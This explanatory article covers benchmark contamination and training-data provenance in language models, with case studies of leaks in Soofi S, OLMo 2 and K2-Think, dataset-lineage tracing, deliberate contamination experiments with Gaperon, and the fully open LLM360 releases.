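# Training-data provenance and benchmark contamination in open and closed language models

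## What data provenance and benchmark contamination are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to measure what a language model can do. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the training data for the team's model, Soofi S, contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark on which the team had reported scores. The team's monitoring had shown nothing unusual, and outsiders found the questions by reading the team's published dataset.

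Data provenance is the record of a dataset's sources, the steps that changed it, and any models that generated parts of it. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's test items or close equivalents, so that its score overstates its ability on unseen items. Good provenance records can make contamination easy to catch. *MindLoom* (2026), a method for generating reasoning problems, traces each generated problem to the source of its seed problem and deletes it if the seed came from a benchmark the project uses for testing. Without that record, researchers would have to recognise disguised test questions from their text alone, which is much harder.

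*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmark validity, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. The risk comes from how they build training data.

### Where test items can enter

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Mid-training, which some teams call annealing, continues next-token prediction on more carefully selected data with a lot of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, often while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and the training process rewards those that pass a check.

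*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in mid-training. A short stage on long documents comes next, followed by fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Soofi S was trained on about 20 trillion tokens in pretraining and 6.6 trillion in annealing, so a stage's name does not reliably indicate its size.

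Test items can enter at any of these stages. A web crawl for pretraining picks up benchmarks that people have posted online. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that providers can also gather training data from calls to their hosted models. An evaluator who sends test questions to such a model gives them to a company that may use them to train its next one.

Mid-training data already look more like benchmark questions. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when developers keep these data secret, outsiders cannot rule out that they include the evaluation itself. They point to experiments on models whose mid-training data are secret, in which reinforcement learning worked as well with spurious rewards as with true ones. A reward unrelated to correctness cannot teach a model mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the weights.

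A small amount of contaminated data during fine-tuning is enough to raise benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks, for a slightly smaller total. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for one Olmo 3 model. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

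Test content can also reach a model through synthetic data. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) calls contamination direct when the base model's pretraining data included a test's source documents, and indirect when a stronger model trained on those documents and then generated synthetic data for the smaller model. In the indirect case, the smaller model can acquire some of what the stronger model memorised, even if it was never trained on the test questions.

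### What a score is meant to estimate

A dataset normally comes in splits: a train split for training, a test split for scoring, and often a validation split for choosing settings. A split is only a label on a file, so a program can still load test questions as training data, and questions labeled "train" are not necessarily safe to train on.

The separation matters because a benchmark's questions stand in for a much larger population of questions that somebody might ask. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens a benchmark to a standardized test, whose questions serve the same purpose. A model that answers 60% of 500 unseen questions correctly would probably answer about 60% of similar ones, with a standard error of roughly 2.2 percentage points. Adding questions shrinks that error, but contamination pushes the score mostly in one direction,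 and a longer test with the same share of leaked questions would be off by just as much.

Contamination may distort models' rankings less than their scores. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* notes that image classifiers' results on old and possibly contaminated benchmarks have tracked their results on new test sets built by the same procedure. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite work in which the amount of score inflation depends on model size, which can change rankings as well as scores.

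### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developer released. The table shows the usual pattern. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

| Released to the public | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No, or only part | Yes |
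| Code for data preparation and training | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Usually not | Yes |

Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if outsiders can run it on any input and obtain the full probability distribution it computes. Several tests for contamination depend on those probabilities. Olmo 3 and the models of LLM360, an initiative to publish every part of the training process, belong in the last column.

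The phrase "open source" blurs the distinction between the last two columns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most public models called open source are more accurately described as open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and don't include their training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined supplied the data recipe that the formal definition of open source AI requires.

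That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires a complete description of the training data, including their provenance, and a list of the public datasets with directions for obtaining them. Developers do not have to release data they cannot share, so a model can qualify as open source even if auditors cannot inspect some of its training text. Some models go further. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, where researchers inserted new information into the training data and then watched the model memorise and forget it.

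### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose that a share *c* of a benchmark's items is contaminated. Let *a'* be the model's accuracy on those items and *a* its accuracy on the rest. The published score is the weighted average of the two:

score = *c·a'* + (1 − *c*)*·a*

If a model would have had accuracy *a* on the whole benchmark without contamination, but has accuracy *a'* on the contaminated fraction *c*, its score is too high by *c*(*a'* − *a*). With *c* = 0.25, *a* = 0.60 and *a'* = 0.90, the score is 0.225 + 0.450 = 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this difference the estimated performance gain and compute it by subtracting the score on the clean items from the score on the whole benchmark.

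For a fully open model, an outside auditor can work out all the terms. The auditor searches the training data for each test item to get *c*, then runs the model on the two groups to get *a'* and *a*. But *c* depends on whether an item must appear in full to count as contaminated or whether a partial match is enough, and Singh and colleagues find no obvious answer.

Anyone can rerun a benchmark on an open-weight model and see which answers are right, but without the full training data to search, outsiders cannot reliably sort the items into the two groups. They are left with membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. With a closed model, outsiders have little more than the score and perhaps the individual answers. A score of 67.5% is equally consistent with the example above, a clean model with 67.5% accuracy, and a model with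 half of the test in its training data that has 95% accuracy on that half and 40% on the other. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues, who propose a standard disclosure form for benchmark scores, accept "unknown" as an entry and consider it often the truthful one for closed models.

The formula also assumes that the contaminated items are as hard as the rest, a weakness that better access does not remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, examined this assumption with pairs of models that differed only in whether the researchers had planted test items in the training data. The clean model's score showed what the contaminated model would have scored without the planted items. When the planted items were hard, removing them from the test left an easier test and failed to recover the clean score.

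In the example above, the formula gives an inflation of 7.5 points whether the leaked quarter of the test was hard or easy. If it was hard, and the model would have answered only 40% of it unaided, the clean score is 55% and the true inflation is 12.5 points. If it was easy, and the model would have answered 80% of it unaided, the true inflation is only 2.5 points.

A large *c* also does not guarantee a large error. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that further training on fresh data dilutes the effect of leaked items, and that later fine-tuning can overwrite memorised ones, which brings *a'* back toward *a*. The experiments used one mathematics benchmark and models of at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain. They are still a good reason to treat "the test was in the training data" and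 "the score is inflated" as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

### Copies, semantic duplicates and practice

An exact copy is a test item that appears word for word in the training data, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses or solves the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does this with different variable names, a different method and its own description. A model that learns the training text has learned what it needs to solve the test item, but a search for matching word sequences would probably miss the duplicate.

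Angulo and colleagues sort contamination differently, by the precaution that fails to stop it. They call it direct when the item itself reached training in any wording, because keeping the test private would have prevented that. (The quantum field theory paper uses the same word more broadly.) Their other categories survive a private test:

- **Derivative:** the training data contain the documents from which the authors wrote the questions, such as the published case reports behind a private medical benchmark.
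- **Temporal:** the training data postdate the event that the question asks the model to predict.
- **Distributional:** the question is new, but its template is so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. No record of training data could show this, and it falls outside the definition of contamination given above.

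The categories can be hard to apply. Two outside coders agreed only weakly when they used a scheme based on them to code published evaluation documents. They disagreed mainly about when a category applied at all.

The hardest distinction to draw is between semantic duplicates and ordinary practice. Few people would call it cheating when students prepare for an exam with past papers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one trained on 3 school mathematics problems of a certain style and the other on 10,000. The first may need real multi-step reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may need only familiar pattern completion. The guide uses the term "task contamination" for cases where a benchmark's training examples appear in pretraining data. The older convention allows this, since a train split exists for training. It becomes a problem when the developer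 presents the score as performance on an unfamiliar task.

*ConStat* (2024) departs from the traditional definition of contamination as any flow of information from the benchmark into training. It defines contamination by its result, as inflated performance that does not carry over to the real task, however the developer achieved it. This would include the case of a team that never trained on a test item but kept choosing whichever version of its model scored best. A leak that did not inflate performance would not count.

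An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues shows why the choice of definition has consequences. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from about 66% to about 86%, and it rose as much on the untouched half as on the duplicated half. Put those figures into the formula and the inflation comes out at roughly zero, because *a* has climbed along with *a'*. Yet accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles did not move. They call this pattern shallow generalization: the model improved at MuSR, including MuSR questions absent from the fine-tuning data, without any visible improvement at the broader skill. (The evidence for that last part is thin, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles both before and after.)

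Spiesberger and colleagues raise the main objection to their own view, which is that developers may reasonably want to include every common task in the training distribution, and users whose problems the model solves have no reason to care how it learned to solve them. They accept this but ask developers to say openly that the usual separation of training and test data no longer holds. They also doubt that interpolating between familiar examples will always work as well as being able to handle unfamiliar ones. Much of the disagreement disappears once people state what they take a score to show. If a model has trained on 10,000 similar problems, a high score is decent evidence that it can do school mathematics of that style, but poor evidence that it can reason through an unfamiliar kind of problem.

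## How test questions enter training sets through inherited data

Developers rarely write training text themselves. They take it from web crawls, from datasets that other teams have published, and from models that rewrite both. A test question in any of these sources, or in the earlier data they draw on, can enter a new model's training set without anyone on the team having seen it.

### Web copies and the filters that favour them

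Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *GAPERON* how benchmark questions on a website entered one model's training data. While building Gaperon, a family of fully open French and English models, at the French research institute Inria, they searched the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for benchmark questions. They found an educational website that had a large part of the electrical engineering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 subjects, along with answers and explanations. The site's pages had entered DCLM, a filtered web corpus that the Allen Institute used to train OLMo 2.

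Godey and colleagues searched for the raw text of each MMLU question and found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's training data and 1% in OLMo 1's. Both figures are rough because the search missed copies with different formatting and counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches.

Some benchmarks are made of web text. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the right continuation of a short passage, and many of its passages come from the how-to site WikiHow. The Gaperon team found the end of the passage followed by the correct continuation in OLMo 2's training data for 19% of the WikiHow items. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 76.7% on the items found in its data and 72.4% on WikiHow items overall, a gap of 4.3 points. Seven other models had gaps of 0.5 to 2.6 points on the same items, so part of OLMo 2's gap probably arose because these items are easier,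 unless the other models had seen them too.

OLMo 2 shows no extra advantage on the MMLU questions found in its training data. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest, but one of the Gaperon models had the same gap, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 8.4 points. Without these comparisons, a reader could easily mistake OLMo 2's gap for memorisation.

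Both OLMo models were trained on web crawls, so the use of crawls alone does not explain the rise from 1% to 24%. Godey and colleagues suspected the quality filter. A crawl contains far more text than developers want, so they train a small classifier to score each page and keep only the high-scoring ones. To see how such classifiers score test questions, the team planted 35 benchmark items among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GPQA and ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each item was a separate document that included its solution. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

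DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that top 5% keeps all the leaked items and discards 95% of the collection, so the leaked items' share of the remaining text is 20 times larger (1/0.05) than before.

The classifiers' training data may explain this. DCLM's classifier was trained to separate general web text from good examples, which were synthetic instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A short question with a direct answer and a little reasoning resembles both. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, another web corpus, was trained on ratings of how useful pages would be for teaching schoolchildren, and it also ranked exam questions high. The Gaperon team's classifier was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, and it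 did not noticeably favour exam questions.

Thirty-five items is a small sample, and a real web copy of an item often shares its page with menus and other clutter that could lower its score. The two OLMo models may also have differed in more than their filters. Still, the filters that produced the most efficient training data also ranked benchmark items highest. Developers often choose a filter by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their benchmark scores, so a filter could win partly because it lets more test questions through.

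### A test set labelled "train"

Web copies of test questions enter training sets because nobody was looking for them. The Soofi S team deliberately collected benchmark data but intended to take only the part that is open for training.

Soofi S comes from a publicly funded German consortium. For its annealing stage, the team built a dataset called QA-base by paraphrasing the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. Droste and colleagues point to similar material in the data for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, so the practice was not unusual. A script selected which part of each benchmark to use by the name of the split.

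GPQA has no training split. Its whole evaluation set is a single split, labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face, the site where most teams share datasets. The script therefore took the entire test. The rest of the pipeline paraphrased the questions and translated them into German.

The team tracked benchmark scores from checkpoint to checkpoint during annealing and would have investigated a sudden jump on any one benchmark, but none occurred. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers. This gain of 11.1 points looked ordinary because, over the same stage, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the annealing pool, and the team had shuffled it evenly through the stage, so the leaked questions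 were spread out.

It is unclear how much of the 11.1 points is inflation. Annealing on selected science and mathematics text should raise a science score anyway, and the team has not reported training a second copy of the model without QA-base. The benchmark is now too easy for the strongest models. Vals AI's public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new releases. But a model at 43% scores far below that, and a few points can still change its rank among models of its size.

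Shortly after the release in July 2026, outsiders who were reading the published dataset recognised the GPQA questions. The team confirmed the finding and checked the rest of QA-base. The same mistake had let in three more tests whose only split had the label "train" or "validation":

- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- BLiMP, a test of grammar
- the Inverse Scaling tasks, a collection on which larger models tended to do worse

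The team had reported scores on only one of the four benchmarks, GPQA. It disclosed all four so that anyone testing Soofi S on the other three would not mistake the results for ability.

The team removed GPQA from its tables and recalculated every model's averages without it. It also withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA, and released a corrected QA-base. These steps fix the published comparison but don't change the model's weights, so any new GPQA score for Soofi S is still unreliable.

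For future training, the team replaced selection by name with a list of approved splits that it compiles from each benchmark's original publication. It will also screen its final training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in its evaluation suite. The list would have prevented this incident, but the screen might well have missed the paraphrases.

Some teams already check each benchmark individually. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* lists benchmarks to search for when cleaning the training data of SmolLM3, a small model. Its notes record where the questions are in each benchmark. For GPQA, they give the Diamond subset and the column that holds the questions, and for some other benchmarks they specify the test split. Someone has to open every benchmark once to write such notes, a step the Soofi script skipped.

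The corrected QA-base still contains paraphrased training questions from the unaffected benchmarks, so training on similar questions may still affect scores. Soofi S scores 10.8 points higher than Olmo 3 on HumanEval and 7.4 points higher on MBPP, but 1.1 points lower on LBPP, a programming benchmark designed with contamination in mind. Training on problems similar to those in HumanEval and MBPP could produce this pattern, but so could differences in what the three benchmarks test.

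### Tracing a dataset's ancestors

The Soofi team had built QA-base itself, so it could check its own scripts to find the mistake. A team that downloads a finished dataset usually has only the documentation, which may list sources that were themselves compiled from other sources.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, reconstruct these histories automatically. A dataset's data lineage is the chain of earlier datasets from which its builders drew, and the team represents it as a graph. Each dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from each source to every dataset that took material from it. The graph covers post-training data, meaning data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each dataset, the program works through four steps:

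1. It checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face, and dates it by its upload or its paper, whichever came first.
2. It collects the dataset's description page and any papers, code repositories and blog posts about it.
3. Language-model agents read this material and list the datasets that the builders used, leaving out any that they mentioned only for comparison or evaluation. For each source, the agents record how the builders used it (copying it whole, for example, or rewriting its questions), the supporting evidence and a confidence level.
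4. Another agent merges the lists, matches informal names to exact dataset identifiers, and deletes impossible links, such as a source that is newer than its supposed descendant. Human experts review the links with low confidence.

The program then repeats the procedure on every source it finds, stopping at datasets that have no identifiable sources or that came out before 2020. Li and colleagues started with 83 popular text datasets for mathematics, code, science and general use, and ended with 430 datasets and 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 steps, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose data, because their builders keep refining the same few collections. Nineteen datasets drew directly on the same set of competition problems.

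A link in the graph shows only that test questions could have travelled along it. To measure how many did, the team searched the datasets for exact copies of questions from five benchmarks and found copies in 19 datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Training dataset | Benchmark | Test items found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 3,502 of 4,406 (79%) |
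| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 of 4,406 (58%) |
| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 1,672 of 4,406 (38%) |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Omni-MATH | 1,275 of 4,406 (29%) |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 45 of 101 (45%) |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | SciBench (university science) | 456 of 690 (66%) |
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA | 811 of 817 (99%) |

Caco-1.3M, a large collection of reasoning examples, contains 1,672 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. It inherited them from DeepScaleR and Big-Math-RL-Verified, whose builders took problems directly from Omni-MATH. A developer who looked for benchmark names among Caco's immediate sources would not find Omni-MATH, and would then train on its problems.

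The table also includes OpenHermes 2.5, which supplied examples of good text for training DCLM's classifier. The classifier may therefore have learned to favor exam questions partly from benchmark questions.

It is debatable whether DeepScaleR's builders did anything wrong. Omni-MATH problems are good training material, and training on them distorts no results if nobody reports the model's Omni-MATH score. Results can be distorted when another team inherits the problems and reports a score. Li and colleagues recommend that developers not evaluate on any benchmark whose questions appear in their sources, which is enough to protect the developers' own results. They also want builders to leave out test questions altogether, since nobody can foresee which benchmarks later users will evaluate on. That stricter rule deprives builders of some hard problems, but it works even if some later users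 don't read the documentation.

Lineage tracing cannot recover a source that a dataset's builders omit or conceal, and the language models that read the documentation can make mistakes. If the builders describe a dataset only as "based on" another, the agent guesses the relation or records it as direct copying. The graph also does not separate a dataset's splits. The Soofi team believed and reported that QA-base contained only training splits, so a link from GPQA to QA-base would not have revealed the error by itself.

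A documented link between datasets survives even when someone has rewritten every question, which Li and colleagues argue gives lineage an advantage over text matching. After such a rewrite, however, the link no longer shows whether any test questions were carried over. Li and colleagues count leaked questions by exact match, so the table omits rewritten copies and the true numbers may be higher.

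### K2-Think and its inherited olympiad problems

Omni-MATH problems had already reached a prominent model, K2-Think, through inherited data. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2-Think in September 2025 and announced that it outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times larger (MBZUAI, 2025). K2-Think has 32 billion parameters and is based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

In their technical report, *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) name both datasets they added. They used AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled for fine-tuning and Guru, a collection of nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, for reinforcement learning. One of their main tests was Omni-MATH-HARD, which consists of the 173 Omni-MATH problems with the two highest difficulty ratings.

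Guru includes problems from DeepScaleR, which includes problems from Omni-MATH. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab compared Guru with Omni-MATH and found at least 87 of the 173 evaluation problems in K2-Think's training data. Test problems could also have entered through the fine-tuning data, because AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains 1,275 Omni-MATH problems by Li and colleagues' count.

Omni-MATH-HARD had a large influence on the headline result, an average over four mathematics tests in which every question counts equally. It contains 173 of the 263 questions, while the other three tests, all from recent competitions, have 30 each. The table splits the average into Omni-MATH-HARD and the other three tests, using the scores that Cheng and colleagues reported.

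| Model | Omni-MATH-HARD | Other three tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think (32 billion parameters) | 60.7% | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.8% | 85.4% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 53.2% | 86.0% | 64.4% |

K2-Think led GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 0.8 points, or about two questions out of 263. If the leak raised K2-Think's accuracy on the 87 problems by 2.4 points, it accounts for the whole lead. K2-Think was behind both larger models on the other three tests.

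Separate scores for the 87 leaked problems and the other 86 would give a first estimate of how much the leak helped. The larger models may also have trained on Omni-MATH, which outsiders cannot check because the developers have not released the training data. Even so, a two-question lead on a test with half its problems leaked is very weak evidence that a small model had caught up with much larger ones.

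Mismatched dates undermined K2-Think's programming score. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The evaluation period must begin after the newest problem in any training source. If a dataset's builders remove only problems from after October and an evaluator tests on everything from July onward, four months of problems are in both the training data and the test.

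Cheng and colleagues tested K2-Think on problems from July 2024 to February 2025. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came out in May 2025, after all of those problems were public. The SRI Lab found about 22% of K2-Think's LiveCodeBench questions in the training data. Li and colleagues reported 45% for the same dataset, but they used a set of 101 questions that may differ from the set K2-Think's developers used.

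The developers later built a successor with 70 billion parameters. According to MBZUAI's announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), they decontaminated Guru by searching it for questions from the main evaluation benchmarks and removing the matches. They also replaced Qwen2.5 with their own base model, whose training data they had curated themselves. MBZUAI did not mention the SRI Lab's findings in the announcement. It also did not explain how the team had matched questions, so it is unclear whether the search would catch a paraphrase. However, it published the cleaned dataset, so outsiders can check.

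### Questions typed into a vendor's chatbot

Anyone can find a leaked question in a published dataset, but outsiders cannot see what happens to a question that a researcher types into a company's chatbot.

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how often researchers took this risk in the first year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from ChatGPT's web interface, but from March 2023 it excluded data that customers sent through the API, its interface for other software. They reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 90 of them, about 42%, had used the web interface. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets.

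Test questions that researchers send in prompts may be unusually valuable for training, because the researcher normally adds instructions for the task and some included the correct answers as examples. A company would also have difficulty filtering them out, because the prompt surrounds the question with other text and researchers sometimes reword the question to test the model's robustness. Tests kept off the web were exposed too. Some researchers had written their own datasets and never published them, so once they used those datasets in prompts, OpenAI may have been the only other organisation with a copy.

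The figure of 4.7 million counts exposed items, and there is no evidence of how many OpenAI trained on. It also gives little information about test splits in particular, because about 94% of the items came from datasets that the researchers had treated as a whole. Items from identified test and development splits made up 5.6%, or roughly 260,000. Where a paper did not mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that it had used the full dataset, which may inflate the total. Unpublished experiments and prompts that researchers tried out beforehand are not counted and would raise the true number.

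Most of the exposure happened before OpenAI opened its API to ChatGPT's models in March 2023, after which use of the web interface fell quickly. The incentive problem is more lasting. Reiter (2024), in *data contamination worries*, points out that one careless researcher can spoil a test for everyone by posting the test data in a public repository or including them in prompts to a model. A careful colleague who later gives that model the same test also gets compromised results.

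### Adding the test sets deliberately

Neither the Soofi S team nor the K2-Think team has published a version of its model trained without the contaminated data, so it is hard to estimate how much contamination affected their results. Godey and colleagues instead studied the effect by deliberately contaminating their own models.

Researchers took the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model late in its training and trained it on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary data mixed with benchmark test sets. They shuffled the answer choices in some test items to add variety. The test sets' share of the mixture varied between runs, up to 75%, and the higher shares required repeating the test sets several hundred times.

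The gains were smaller than one might expect. The model's average score matched that of Qwen 2 7B, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, only once the test sets made up 16% of the mixture. No run produced perfect scores, and the team thinks the ordinary data in the mixture hindered full memorisation. When the test sets made up more than 75% of the mixture, the model did memorise them, but its scores collapsed whenever the evaluation prompt differed even slightly from the training format.

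Larger models seem to gain more from contamination. With test sets in the training mixture, the average score rose by 0.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 8.3 points for the 8-billion model and 15.3 points for the 24-billion model. These averages cover different sets of tasks, so the gains are only roughly comparable. The contaminated 24-billion model scored 81.1%, overtaking OLMo 2 32B (79.3%), which it had trailed by more than 13 points before the contamination.

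The contaminated 8-billion-parameter model also improved on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that the team had kept out of the mixture. Its score rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3%, while its scores on three other held-out tests changed much less. The model may have learned medical facts from related questions in the leaked tests, or it may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, a good result on one new benchmark would not have shown that this model was uncontaminated.

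The training reduced writing quality, which a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would miss. When a language model graded short story continuations, the contaminated versions scored about half a point lower on each of coherence, style and originality, while grammar scores hardly changed.

These results do not apply directly to accidental leaks. QA-base, only part of which was GPQA, made up 0.05% of Soofi S's annealing pool, while the Gaperon runs with held-out results used test-set shares of at least 8%. The results do suggest that a leak must be large or frequently repeated to raise a mid-sized model's average across many benchmarks by several points. A smaller leak could still decide a close comparison on a single test, as may have happened with K2-Think.

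The Gaperon team chose not to decontaminate its ordinary training data. Others would compare its models with closed models, and with open models whose developers had not decontaminated thoroughly, so cleaning the data would have put Gaperon at a disadvantage. Godey and colleagues describe this as a game between developers, in which contamination benefits a developer who values the extra benchmark points more than the lost writing quality and is unlikely to be caught. They think both conditions currently hold for mild contamination, so a developer may end up with some of it "knowingly or not". The team's only evidence for this judgement about what developers value is its own experience. If the judgement is right, developers will have more reason to clean their data once outsiders get better at detecting leaks, or once the field adopts tests on which seeing the questions in advance helps less.

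## What a fully documented training pipeline lets an auditor check

Outsiders found the leaks in Soofi S and K2-Think because their teams had published or named the training datasets. A public dataset can show that a test question was available for training. An auditor needs other records to find out when the model trained on the question, whether its answers improved afterwards, and what the team did to remove such questions. LLM360 set out to publish all of these records.

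### LLM360, from Amber to K2-Horizon

Researchers at MBZUAI, the AI company Petuum and several American universities started LLM360 in 2023. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, described three problems that arise when developers publish little more than a model's final weights:

- **Data provenance:** outsiders cannot check the training data for bias or for overlap with benchmarks.
- **Reproducibility:** Meta disclosed the data mixture for its first LLaMA model but not the code that processed it. Models trained on an open reconstruction of that mixture did not fully match LLaMA's benchmark results.
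- **Open collaboration:** without intermediate checkpoints, researchers who want to study how a model changes during training have to train one themselves.

The team also compared 14 earlier models with public weights across seven categories of disclosure. Only four, the latest from February 2023, came with enough information to reproduce the order of the training data. The developers of the two newest, Mistral and Yi, disclosed nothing in any category.

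LLM360 released its first models, Amber and CrystalCoder, in December 2023. Each has about 7 billion parameters. For Amber, the team shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens of text, divided them into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after training on each one. It published the chunks and checkpoints along with the code and training logs. CrystalCoder, which specialises in English and programming, came with 143 checkpoints.

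A larger model, K2-65B, and a pretraining corpus called TxT360 followed in 2024. The LLM360 developers built the corpus from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from curated sources such as Wikipedia and court opinions. *K2-V2* (2025) explains that they removed near-duplicates across the whole corpus so that any repetition during training would be deliberate.

K2-V2 is a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025 that its developers call "360-open". Under the definition in MBZUAI's *K2* (2025), a developer must publish the pretraining corpus, the data for mid-training and fine-tuning, and the training logs and settings. Instead of the pretraining corpus, the developer may publish its exact composition and the recipe for building it.

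LLM360's models now come from the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory that MBZUAI launched in May 2025. Its newest family, K2-Horizon, came out in September 2026 and has six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

### What each record can answer

An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for a test item, and sometimes the corpus's dates are enough to rule the item out. The K2-V2 team gives a cut-off date for most of its pretraining sources, such as July 2024 for Common Crawl and November 2024 for its main collection of mathematical web pages. Neither source can contain questions written for a 2025 competition. But the team gives no date for its code data, and the later training stages used other datasets, so an auditor would still have to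 search the code data and those later datasets.

Finding an item in the corpus does not prove that the model learned from it. During Amber's training, the loss (a measure of prediction error) stopped being a valid number on four of the 360 chunks. The team skipped those chunks and repeated the first four to complete the training schedule. A test question in a skipped chunk was in the corpus but did not contribute to the final model, while a question in one of the first four chunks contributed twice.

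An auditor therefore needs the order of the data as well. Amber's numbered chunks provide it directly. The K2-Horizon team shuffled its data with fixed random seeds, so an outsider with the same input files and settings can recreate the shuffle. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models also trained on the same batches at every step, and so did the 7-billion and 32-billion models. An auditor can thus compare how the same leaked question affected two models at the same point in training, which is useful because the Gaperon experiments suggested that larger models gain more from contamination.

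An auditor can use training logs to determine which parts of a run led to the final model. When the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model spiked, the team often went back to a saved checkpoint and discarded the training since then. On 40 occasions, it rewound the run by more than one checkpoint interval. An auditor who counted the discarded stretches would overstate how often the final model was trained on a benchmark question.

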